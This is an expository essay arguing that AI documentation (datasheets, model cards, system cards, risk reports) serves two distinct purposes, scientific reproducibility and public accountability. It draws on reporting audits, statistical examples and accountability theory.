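# Scientific Transparency and Public Accountability: Two Purposes of AI Documentation

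## What AI documentation is and the argument that it has two purposes

AI documentation is written information about how people made, tested and released a dataset, a model or an AI system. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs or sentences. A model is a program that has learned patterns from a dataset, and an AI system is a product that combines one or more models with other software. Documentation gives the people who buy, use or are affected by these products some of the knowledge that their builders have. Since 2018, researchers in companies and universities have proposed standard formats for it, and the developers of leading models now usually publish documentation with each new release.

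Authors who recommend the practice tend to give two reasons for it. One is scientific transparency, meaning disclosure that lets other researchers check, reproduce and build on a result. The other is public accountability, meaning that a developer must explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Accountability in this sense is closely tied to risk management, which means identifying possible harms, estimating them, reducing them and deciding whether what remains is acceptable. There is an argument, found in pieces across the literature, that transparency and accountability are separate purposes and that a document written for one will serve the other badly. The two often appear together, however, as if any good document would satisfy both.

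### The main formats

The first format was the datasheet, which a dataset's creators write for the people who will train or test models on it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply even the simplest component with a sheet describing how it performs and what it is good for. They posted a draft in March 2018 and kept revising it. The January 2020 version has seven groups of questions, which cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Creators have to say, for instance, who paid for the work and whether the people in the data consented. In trials, product teams at two large US technology companies tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these had their own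 section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommended that organisations refuse to register any training dataset that lacks a datasheet.

In August 2018 a team at IBM Research proposed the FactSheet, which the supplier of an AI service fills in for its customers. A service here is a function that customers reach over the internet, and it may contain several models, such as one that transcribes speech and another that translates the transcript. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) argued in *FactSheets* that safe components can add up to an unsafe whole, so documents about single datasets and models are not enough. Their precedent was the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written assurance that its product meets a standard. Unlike certification by an outside body,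 a declaration relies on the manufacturer's own tests. A FactSheet covers the purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance of the service. A sample version that IBM later gave to its own developers had 39 questions, including whether any third party had tested the service and how someone might attack or abuse it.

The model card followed in October 2018, although people usually date it to 2019, when it was presented at a conference. It is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model, written by whoever releases the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, gave it nine sections, which cover what the model is, its intended use, how and on what data it was tested, the results, and any ethical concerns or caveats. Above all, they wanted developers to break results down by group. Commercial face recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned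 women, and this had come out only after release, when people affected by the failures reported them. One of the paper's two sample cards is for a program that detects smiles in photographs. It shows that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling much more often than other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The other card compares two versions of a classifier that rates how toxic an online comment is. The earlier version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Model cards spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them.

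System cards cover the product built around a model as well as the model itself. *Policy Cards* (2025) defines them as summaries of a deployed system's risks, mitigations and performance. An early academic proposal, *System Cards for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (2022), treated the card as the output of an audit of an automated decision system. Companies have since used the name for documents they write about their own products. Proposals for the contents of system cards have also become more ambitious. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) asks for a running record of hazards and fixes across versions, which the developer's staff can act on and outsiders can consult. In ordinary usage, "model card" and "system card" are no longer clearly distinct. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) treats both as names for the model report, in which a developer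 publicly reports its safety testing of a newly deployed model. "Model report" is the more useful umbrella term, because the title a company chooses reveals little about a document's contents.

The risk report is the most recent of these formats, and in it a developer argues how much risk its models pose and why that level is acceptable. The underlying analysis is older than the format. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, describe risk assessment as identifying, analysing and evaluating threats and vulnerabilities, and note that product teams typically carry out the related impact assessments for their own use, before development starts. A risk report is for people who have to decide whether to accept the developer's conclusion: the developer's own managers, regulators, outside reviewers and, if the report is published, the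 public. It therefore has to explain how the results support that conclusion, whereas a model card can consist of results alone.

### Both purposes in the founding texts

The early proposals included both science and accountability, though neither was the main aim. Gebru and colleagues chiefly wanted to help dataset creators reflect on their choices and dataset users choose well. But their introduction also lists greater accountability and greater reproducibility among the benefits. Reproducibility, which here means that someone else can repeat the work from its description and get a consistent result, is a stated secondary objective. A researcher without access to a dataset could use its datasheet to build a similar one, and several of the questions, such as those on sampling, are included partly for that purpose. On the public side, the paper names policymakers, consumer advocates, the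 people whose data the dataset contains and the communities that a resulting model may affect. The accountability they describe is mostly within the machine learning community, which is much weaker than having to answer to a court or a regulator.

The model card paper goes further on both purposes. For researchers, Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals (ranges that show how far a measured figure might be off by chance), an account of how the developer calculated them, and test data that third parties can obtain, so that cards are statistically accurate and open to verification. Their list of readers also includes policymakers, who can learn how a system may fail people, and individuals affected by a model, who may use a card "to pursue remedies". Pursuing remedies is accountability in the full sense, because it involves a person with a grievance and somebody who must respond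 to it.

Neither paper discusses whether the needs of the two kinds of reader might conflict. The closest thing to a warning from that year is a footnote in Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (December 2018), which proposed a related format for documenting collections of text and speech. The paper gave a scientific reason for the format, that readers need to know whose language a dataset contains before they can tell how far a result generalises, and an ethical one, that systems trained on unsuitable data harm people. One example is a program for judging the mood of a text that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" appeared near negative words in its training text. The paper argued that good documentation helps with both problems, but the footnote adds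 that they must not be conflated, because a system can be accurate on a test set and still do harm in the world.

### The argument

No single work seems to set out the whole argument. Assembled from several, it runs like this:

1. What a document should contain depends on what its reader will do with it.
2. Researchers check, reproduce and extend results, so documentation for them promotes good scientific practice.
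3. The public and its representatives judge conduct and demand answers, so documentation for them serves accountability and risk management.
4. The two uses need different content.

Therefore a document written for one purpose will serve the other badly, unless its authors design it for both.

The closest thing to a canonical statement of this argument is *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches*, a review by researchers at the European Commission (Micheli, Hupont and colleagues, 2023). It screened more than 2,200 papers, found 36 distinct approaches to documentation and sorted them by aim. Sixteen aimed at accountability, which the review describes as giving evidence that a developer followed a correct protocol and giving reliable information to the public and to decision-makers. Eleven aimed at reproducibility, mainly to benefit researchers and developers, though the review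 notes that monitoring bodies may want the same detail. It also suggests separate versions for separate readers, which is close to the conclusion above. The most common aim, found in 23 approaches, was to raise ethical awareness, so science and accountability are not the only purposes of documentation. AI developers were among the intended readers of 32 approaches, regulators of only 12 and society at large of only 6.

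The idea that content should depend on the reader's task came largely from people who had watched developers try to write these documents. Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, interviewed six data scientists about what they would want from a FactSheet. One wanted orderly internal notes so that other researchers could reproduce results, and another needed a report for a business manager with no training in statistics. When the team then asked developers to write FactSheets, they struggled to decide what to include, partly because they could not tell whether the reader would be a testing team or an industry regulator. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, concluded that no single template could meet every reader's needs, and tried out a procedure that starts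 by identifying the readers. BAIR, an AI research group at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the same point by comparing documentation to the information people need about a building, where occupants need exit signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports.

Many sources say that documentation serves science and that it serves accountability, often in the same paragraph. Chmielinski and colleagues say transparency makes clear who is responsible for which behaviour of a system, which gives injured people legal recourse. They say it also rewards rigour, because others can follow the published details and repeat the work. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, calls transparency a precondition for both public accountability and scientific innovation. The 2025 comparison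 of model reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, says that publishing builds public trust and improves evaluation science. Practitioners draw the distinction too. In the interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), some builders of systems that combine several AI agents linked transparency to open code that others could rerun, while those in heavily regulated work linked it to audits.

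The word "serves" in the claim about accountability and risk should be read modestly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that documentation does not reduce risk directly, but informs people about tests and limitations so that they may act on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls transparency a necessary foundation for accountability, but one that often falls short without separate means of verification. The argument is therefore only that people who want to hold a developer accountable need a certain kind of document, not that publishing one makes the developer accountable.

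The clearest example of how the public and researchers need different documentation is *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2021). It proposes documents about whole tasks, such as recognising emotions, each written in more than one version. The version for society at large would concentrate on how a system's behaviour can affect people and how they can challenge it. The version for researchers and developers would put more weight on the choices involved in building the system. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction for physicists' use of AI and asks for full methodological transparency towards scientists and an intelligible account for everyone else.

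The sample card for the toxicity classifier lists fully automated moderation as a use its makers do not intend. Someone whose comment a website deleted without human review can cite that line to demand an explanation. A researcher rerunning the classifier on the same test sentences does not need the line, because it does not affect the scores.

The argument has to assume that a developer cannot serve every reader by publishing everything in one document and letting each take what they need. Chmielinski and colleagues give a reason why that might not work. Extensive technical detail makes a document harder to follow for readers without the background, but experts get less from a text that omits it, and a document that is too long or dense is harder for anyone to act on. Chmielinski and colleagues suggest writing different versions and telling readers which one is meant for them.

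## Documentation for researchers: what it takes to check a result

Researchers can check a test result in several ways, and each requires different information from the developer. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 83 of 100 questions correctly. To repeat the result, the developer's own staff run the test again with the same questions, code and settings. To reproduce it, an outside team runs the test with the developer's materials. To replicate it, an outside team writes its own questions and code to measure the same ability and checks whether it gets a similar result.

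The definitions of reproducing and replicating follow *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 to match the rest of science, so an older computing paper may call "replicated" what a newer one calls "reproduced". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses different definitions. It calls a result replicable if it holds on new data, and robust if it holds when somebody analyses the same data in another way, for instance with rewritten code. This distinction helps to separate a finding that depends on one set of questions from one that depends on a quirk in somebody's program.

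A developer needs only good internal records to repeat its own result, and doesn't have to publish anything. Reproducing a result takes the most material. sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a guide to the badges for computing papers, asks authors for their source code, scripts, input data and any infrastructure the experiments need. Reviewers then try to obtain results consistent with the paper's main claims, within an agreed tolerance. Replicating a result takes less material but more explanation, because a team that builds its own test has to know what ability the developer meant to measure, what kinds of question it asked and what it accepted as a correct answer. A developer can therefore keep its questions private, perhaps so that later models cannot train on them, and still publish enough for a replication.

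### The settings behind a score

Results from language models are harder to reproduce because the same model can score very differently depending on how the tester runs it. *Best Practice*, a guide for independent testers, has the fullest official list of settings to record. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The table covers the main items, with some additions for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks.

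| Detail | Why a re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | One name can cover several dated versions. Companies that host the same model may also compress it or shorten the text it can take in. |
| Prompt | The wording and layout of a question affect the answer, and a prompt that suits one model can confuse another. |
| Temperature | This setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Answers vary a little even at zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. |
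| Output limit and reasoning effort | A model that runs out of room before it states its answer gets no credit. More reasoning generally raises scores, above all in fields such as advanced mathematics. |
| Scoring rule | A program, a person or another model may do the marking. If it is a model, its version and instructions matter too. |
| Number of runs | Testers may give the model one attempt at each question or many, and there are several ways to combine the attempts. |
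| Tools and limits for an agent | An agent with internet access may look up the answers, and one with a larger budget can try more approaches. |

A model's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any problem on a single attempt and tries every problem five times. Its expected score is 40% if the tester averages over all attempts, 92% (1 − 0.6⁵) if one success in five is enough to solve a problem, and 32% if most of the five attempts have to succeed. All three figures describe the same set of answers, so a reader who sees only "92%" without the scoring rule learns little about the model.

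Gaps of this size also occur between published scores. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compared results from many sources and found that three organisations' scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. They think differences in setup are the likely cause. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the AI platform Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2, while the evaluator Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Here the two organisations may simply have tested different models, because Llama 3.2 is a family whose largest model is dozens of times the size of its smallest.

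A full list of settings makes a test repeatable but not necessarily sound. Testers often adjust a prompt until the model does well, and the network's guide warns them not to do this on the same questions that produce the final score. It lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes and suggests setting aside 20–30% of the questions for the final run. If a developer ignores this advice but publishes every setting, an outside team that reproduces the test will get the same inflated score and may take it as confirmation. To discover the problem, the team would need new questions or an honest account of how the developer arrived at its prompt.

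### Whether 87 is better than 83

Even with every setting on record, a score on 100 questions is only an estimate of how the model would do on other questions like them. The example of 83 correct answers comes from the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by members of the same international network. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% but leaves out the calculation. The figures match a standard formula known as the Wilson interval, where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

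centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

With p = 0.83 and n = 100, this becomes:

centre = (0.83 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.8178

half-width = 1.96 ÷ 1.0384 × √(0.001411 + 0.000096) = 0.0733

The interval therefore runs from 0.7445 to 0.8911, or about 74% to 89%. If a tester drew many sets of 100 similar questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same interval here but is unreliable for scores near 100%. For a score of 100 out of 100, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model never fails, whereas Wilson's formula gives 96% to 100%. The choice of formula matters in practice because leading models often score close to 100%.

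Suppose a rival model gets 87 out of 100. Its interval runs from 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. Intervals can overlap even when one model is better, so it is better to look at the difference directly. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the difference is 4 points with a margin of about 10 either way, so the rival could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better. At these success rates, each model would have to answer about 610 questions before a 4-point gap was statistically significant by the usual standard.

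If both models answered the same 100 questions, researchers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In the best case for the rival, it correctly answered every question the first model did, plus four more. Even then, if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight, which is more often than the usual standard of one in twenty allows. A score of 87 against 83 on 100 questions therefore cannot establish that the rival is better, whatever the individual answers were.

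To do these calculations, a reader needs the number of questions and, for the more precise comparison, each model's result on every question. A model report that gives only "83%" and "87%" provides neither. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, not for a badly chosen prompt, a marking program that makes mistakes, or questions that the model saw in training.

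### How often the details are missing

The Evaluation Cards project provides the largest count of what testers disclose. In June 2026 its database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The project gathers these results from testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers, and presents them in separate views for researchers and policy readers.

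Reuel and colleagues sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and looked for the basic details needed to re-run each one. For most tests, they required only the temperature and the output limit. For tests of agents, they also required the surrounding software, the test plan and the limits on the agent. At least one required detail was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and both the plan and the limits were missing from every agent test.

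They also compared developers with outside evaluators on 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported scores. On average, the outside evaluators' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' had 0.0%. Because the models and benchmarks were the same, the difference cannot be due to developers having reported on tests that were harder to describe.

Most scores could not be compared with a second report, because 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had scored a model on the same metric, their figures differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases. The rate of disagreement was much lower, at 7.2%, across all pairs with more than one reporter, so it depends heavily on which results one treats as comparable.

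The 96.5% figure probably understates how many results nobody could re-run, because the criterion is so easy to meet. A result with a temperature and an output limit passes even if the prompt and the exact model version are missing. But the figure may overstate how much developers leave out, because a field can be blank in the database even when the original document has the information. For example, the import software might have missed a temperature given in a footnote. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting rather than to their database, but they acknowledge that their collection is incomplete and that the missing results probably differ systematically from the ones they have.

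The 0.0% for developers needs particular care for this reason. It could mean that developers never disclosed these settings, or that the database took their scores from summary tables that leave settings out. Somebody would have to read the original documents for the 180 pairs to find out which. The pairs are also less than half of one per cent of the whole, and benchmarks that attract several testers may not be typical.

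Matching names introduced further errors. Sources write model and benchmark names differently, so the project's software has to match the names that refer to the same one. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, it was right for 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. When the software splits one benchmark into two, a result with two reporters can look like two results with one reporter each, so the true share with a single reporter may be below 98.2%. Merging two benchmarks makes results appear to disagree when they do not.

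The audit by Reuel and colleagues also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of 28 documentation fields filled in. This figure deserves little weight because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching descriptive card in the database. Among the benchmarks for GPT-5, those with a card had 93% of the fields filled in, and those without had 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because the project had yet to obtain cards for the other benchmarks.

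### Whether required reporting improves research

The second premise of the argument for two purposes was that documentation for researchers promotes good scientific practice. The obvious test is whether the research improved, and not just the paperwork, in fields where conferences or journals began to require such documentation.

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a programme to make results easier to check. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist who helped to run it, had surveyed 50 papers from 2018 on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Of these, 55% linked to their code, 20% explained how the authors had chosen their settings and 5% tested the statistical significance of their results. The organisers of the 2019 programme required authors to complete a checklist about their methods, data and statistics. They also expected authors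 to share the code for accepted papers, although they did not require it, and invited volunteers to try to reproduce those papers.

The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The policy may not explain the whole increase, since 67% of papers at ICML, another major conference with its own code policy, had code that year. The checklist had a weaker effect. Pineau and colleagues report that 34% of reviewers found the answers useful for judging a paper. Authors said that they had clearly defined their metrics in 87% of submissions, yet in 36% they said that error bars, which show the uncertainty in a result, did not apply to their work. Only 9% of the papers were mainly theoretical, so it is hard to believe that more than a third had no uncertainty to report. Authors seem to have filled in the checklist without changing what they did.

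Some answers were also doubtful. About 40% of authors said at the first submission that they had provided code, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. For the rest, the code may have been missing, or the reviewers may not have looked for it. Pineau and colleagues found that papers with code got better scores from reviewers, but careful researchers may be more likely both to share code and to write good papers. They concluded they had no firm evidence of an effect on the quality of the work.

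Medicine has used reporting checklists for longer. CONSORT, a guideline for reports of randomised trials, led to more complete reporting on 22 checklist items, according to a 2012 review by Turner and others that Pineau and colleagues cite. The record of PRISMA, a 27-item checklist for papers that review earlier studies, is more mixed. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies of it. In 2017, Page and Moher (who led the writing of PRISMA) combined 57 papers on its uptake. They found that reporting had improved after the guideline came out, but for nine of the items, fewer than 67% of reviews gave the information. Fleming and others found in 2014 that authors were reporting more of the items on PRISMA's list but leaving out relevant details that competing guidelines had included. A checklist can therefore narrow what authors disclose, because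 they treat it as the complete list of what readers need.

All these medical findings are about what authors wrote, and they do not show that the trials or reviews became more careful. Pineau and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's checklist for surgical teams, which has reduced deaths and complications. But surgical staff use that checklist at the operation, when they can still prevent a mistake. Authors fill in a conference checklist after they have run their experiments, so it changes their methods only if they had it in mind from the start.

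Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, distinguish methodological rigour (whether researchers chose suitable methods and applied them properly) from reporting rigour (whether they presented their findings clearly and appropriately). A paper can have one without the other. Geiger and colleagues found that, of the papers in their sample in which people labelled new training data, about two-thirds answered fewer than half of the team's questions about the labelling. They warn against treating this as a measure of bad work, suggesting that researchers may not think to mention good practices that are routine. Conversely, Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a complete record in Reuel and colleagues' database as proof of a rigorous test.

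Documentation can help science even when it doesn't improve the original study. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2016 paper claiming that a program could tell criminals from other people by their faces with very high accuracy. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the criminals' pictures were prison mugshots, while the others came from professional networking profiles. People rarely smile in mugshots, so the program had probably learned to detect smiles. Re-running the code would have confirmed the high accuracy, but Bergstrom and West found the flaw because they knew where the photographs came from.

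The evidence supports the second premise in this weaker form. Requiring documentation gets more information to readers, which lets them find mistakes and build on sound results. There is little sign that it makes researchers do better experiments. In Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*, Pineau called the checklist "just a tool" within a longer process.

Checking a result depends on people willing to do it. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Edward Raff tried to replicate 255 machine learning papers and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but such a large gap suggests that the papers often left out something essential. At NeurIPS in 2019, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about one in eight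 of those accepted. Participation was highest at universities where a professor had made it the final project of a course.

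## Documentation for the public: what it takes to hold a developer to account

A researcher who finds a mistake in a published result can correct it without the developer's help, but holding the developer to account requires someone who can demand an explanation and act if it is unsatisfactory. The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of public bodies in the European Union. Under this definition, an actor has a duty to explain itself to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

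The definition is deliberately narrow so that one can check each part and see which are missing. People often use "accountability" as general praise for openness or good government, and nobody can establish whether an organisation is accountable in that sense.

### The parts of the relationship

The actor can be a person or an organisation. In a large organisation, outsiders often cannot tell who was responsible for a decision because it passed through many people and committees. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can get around it by holding responsible the whole organisation, its head, or each person in proportion to what they did. With AI, responsibility may also be spread across several organisations. For example, one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a bank or a city council uses the product to make decisions about people.

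The forum is a specific person or body, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens distinguishes political forums such as parliaments, legal ones such as courts, administrative ones such as inspectors, professional ones made up of the actor's peers, and social ones such as interest groups and customers. These forums want different information and apply different standards. A court would ask whether a developer broke the law, and other engineers would ask whether its tests were competent, so a developer could satisfy one and fail the other.

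The actor must feel obliged to explain itself, although the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. The explanation must give reasons and be addressed to a particular forum. Bovens excludes propaganda and general information for the public. A model report therefore falls short of accountability, however detailed it is, if the company chooses its contents and addresses it to nobody in particular.

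Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think it is enough that the actor reports and debates its conduct, but Bovens thinks that without possible consequences the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences only have to be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still hold people to account. They may be a fine, the loss of a job or bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can often only expose a problem, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

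By this definition, the general public is a weak forum. Bovens leaves open whether reporting to the public amounts to full accountability, because the public often cannot judge or punish the actor, and there may be no clearly defined group for the actor to debate. In practice, the public depends on courts, regulators, legislators and journalists to ask questions for it, so a document "for the public" has to be useful to them.

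Maranke Wieringa applied this definition to computer systems in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020). She collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018 and sorted the 93 most important by the parts of the accountability relationship. Few of them drew on theories of accountability. She argues that many efforts to make algorithms explainable concentrate on how a system works and don't explain why its owners wanted it or who decided it was good enough. For instance, specifications often leave out the acceptable rate of error, so programmers may end up making that ethical choice without being asked to and without anyone having to defend it.

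Wieringa extends the definition in two ways. The explanation has to cover the whole life of a system, from the decision to build it through testing to its use and maintenance, because both the system and its surroundings change. Several actors may also have to answer to several forums, each for a different part. She warns that a rigorous account of every algorithm would be unworkable, so she suggests starting with systems that substantially affect people.

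### What the document has to contain

The parts of the relationship imply what a public document must contain at a minimum. The table lists this minimum for an imaginary company about to release a medical chatbot.

| Content | Example | What a forum can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The head of products approved the release. | Put questions to the right person. |
| What the company promised | At most 1 in 1,000 conversations will contain dangerous advice. | Judge the company by a standard that it set in advance. |
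| What it found | The rate was 2 in 1,000, and 0.8 in 1,000 after the company added a filter. | See whether the company kept its promise. |
| What it decided, and why | It released the chatbot in English only, because it had not tested the filter in other languages. | Challenge the reasons. |
| What risk remains | A million conversations would include about 800 with dangerous advice. | Decide whether that is acceptable, and prepare for it. |
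| Where to object | A named team answers complaints within 30 days. | Start an inquiry and follow it up. |

The company in the example kept its promise, but people may still think that 800 dangerous conversations are too many. If the document reported only compliance, they would not know to raise this objection. Wieringa would also have a developer explain which alternatives it considered, why it rejected them, and what it changed after its tests. A researcher who wants to measure the rate of dangerous advice again needs none of this, but does need the test conversations and the rule for what counts as dangerous.

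Developers have little guidance on the last row. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers about how developers report evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One recurring problem was that outsiders who found a flaw had no clear way to report it and no assurance of a response. The paper proposes that each report link to a form for objections and name the team that handles them. Developers would also publish their deadlines and criteria for handling objections, and correct the report or test again if an objection proved right.

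Dhar and colleagues also filled in sample cards from what developers had published. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has eleven results on abilities such as mathematics and coding, but nothing in the sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The card for another small model, OLMo 2, has nine results on abilities and a single safety score of 80.6, with no metric to explain it. A regulator could not use these cards to begin questioning either developer about risk, though the gaps may not matter much in themselves, since small models like these probably pose less danger than the leading ones.

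### How a document could reduce risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* divides risk management into five stages. Only the last, mitigation, makes anything safer. Reporting runs alongside all five and can reduce risk only if someone reads a document and acts differently as a result.

One requirement of public documentation is that it warns people in time to protect themselves. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately so that they can strengthen other defences. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a policy institute, told the newsletter that companies should disclose such abilities closer to when they notice them. A warning loses its value with delay, and a developer may know about a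 dangerous ability well before it releases the model.

Readers can also compare a developer's results with its commitments, but only if both are stated in the same terms. OpenAI published a definition of "high risk" and the results of tests for biological risk on its model o1-preview. According to Transformer, an independent analyst could not tell from these multiple-choice tests whether the model met the definition, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

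Comparing developers is harder still. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found that model cards varied so much that readers could not tell whether a developer was hiding missing information or did not have it. For example, Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the sources of the training data with percentages, while its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA concluded that disclosure is more useful for accountability when it is standard and regular than when each company decides what to include.

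Pressure from customers, investors or the press may also hold a developer to account, and there is some evidence for this from other industries. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) reports that when the US government made chemical companies disclose their toxic pollution, some began to reduce it before the press or the public had reacted. Water agencies did something similar when they had to disclose contaminants in drinking water. Managers seem to have acted on the response they expected, which supports the view that possible consequences can be enough. But these companies and agencies had to disclose, whereas a developer that publishes voluntarily can leave out whatever would embarrass it.

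Finally, a document may become evidence in court. If a developer wrote that its chatbot sometimes gave dangerous advice and released it anyway, an injured user could more easily show that the developer knew of the danger. The prospect of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to fix the problem before release, but also a reason to describe it vaguely or not look for it, unless the law penalises that too.

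### Why disclosure often fails

The third premise of the argument for two purposes was that documentation for the public and its representatives serves accountability and risk management, because they judge conduct and demand answers. Researchers who study transparency have long doubted this inference.

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) disputes the assumption that people who can see a system will understand it and can therefore control it. The paper lists ten ways this fails. Disclosure may have no effect on an organisation powerful enough to ignore criticism. The paper's example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood demands for openness. An organisation can also bury important facts among trivial ones, for instance by printing out all its records for an investigator. Even people with total access may not understand a system.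 When image recognition software mislabelled photographs of Black people, engineers who could inspect every part of it could not say exactly where the fault lay.

Ananny and Crawford also object that disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, as if they were shoppers with unlimited time. They would rather examine the people and institutions connected to a system than its internal workings.

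Some of these objections apply less to written explanations than to source code. A reader can understand that a company missed its own safety target without knowing how the model works, and a document about who decided what is already partly about people and institutions. But the objections about power and overload apply fully. A model report of several hundred pages may contain every item in the table above and still be of little use to a legislator who has only an afternoon to read it.

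In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Fox (2007) asks which kinds of transparency produce which kinds of accountability. He argues that transparency works through shame, and that some organisations are shameless. He distinguishes clear transparency, which gives reliable information about how an institution performs and which officials are responsible for what, from fuzzy transparency, which does not reveal how the institution behaves in practice. He also separates soft accountability, in which an institution must answer for its actions, from hard accountability, in which somebody can punish it or make it compensate people it has harmed.

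By Fox's standard, a report with precise benchmark scores can still be fuzzy, because the scores describe the model, not the company. Even a clear report would at most give people grounds to demand answers. They would need a court or a regulator to get compensation.

Evidence from government supports the same conclusion. Zúñiga (2018) surveyed research for an anti-corruption centre in *Does more transparency improve accountability?* She found that transparency is a precondition of accountability in some cases, but the link depends on how far the two have been designed to support each other. A disclosure policy that assigns no body to use the information would clearly be poorly designed.

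The most practical account of what makes disclosure work comes from Weil and colleagues, who study laws that make companies publish specific facts in a standard format, such as calories on menus. They found that successful policies complete what they call an action cycle:

1. A company discloses the information.
2. People notice it, understand it and change what they buy or do.
3. The company notices the change and understands the reason for it.
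4. The company responds by reducing the risk, and not just by improving its figures.

The cycle can break at any step. Customers may not care, or may have no alternative. Companies may improve only what they have to report. Weil and colleagues cite research suggesting that hospitals required to publish some measures of patient safety may let unreported risks grow, or avoid admitting the sickest patients. *Full Disclosure* (2009), a book by the same three researchers, examined eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. It concludes that a successful policy must provide accurate information, stay ahead of companies looking for loopholes and, above all, focus on what ordinary citizens need.

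When the cycle does work, a simple format often helps. Weil and colleagues mention star ratings for car safety and hygiene grades for restaurants, and report that some such ratings have been highly effective. They consider disclosure a poor choice for governments if experts have no agreed way to measure the risk, if nobody can explain it clearly, or if the responsible agency cannot oversee the reporting. They also prefer a ban to a label where some level of harm is unacceptable, as with mercury in food.

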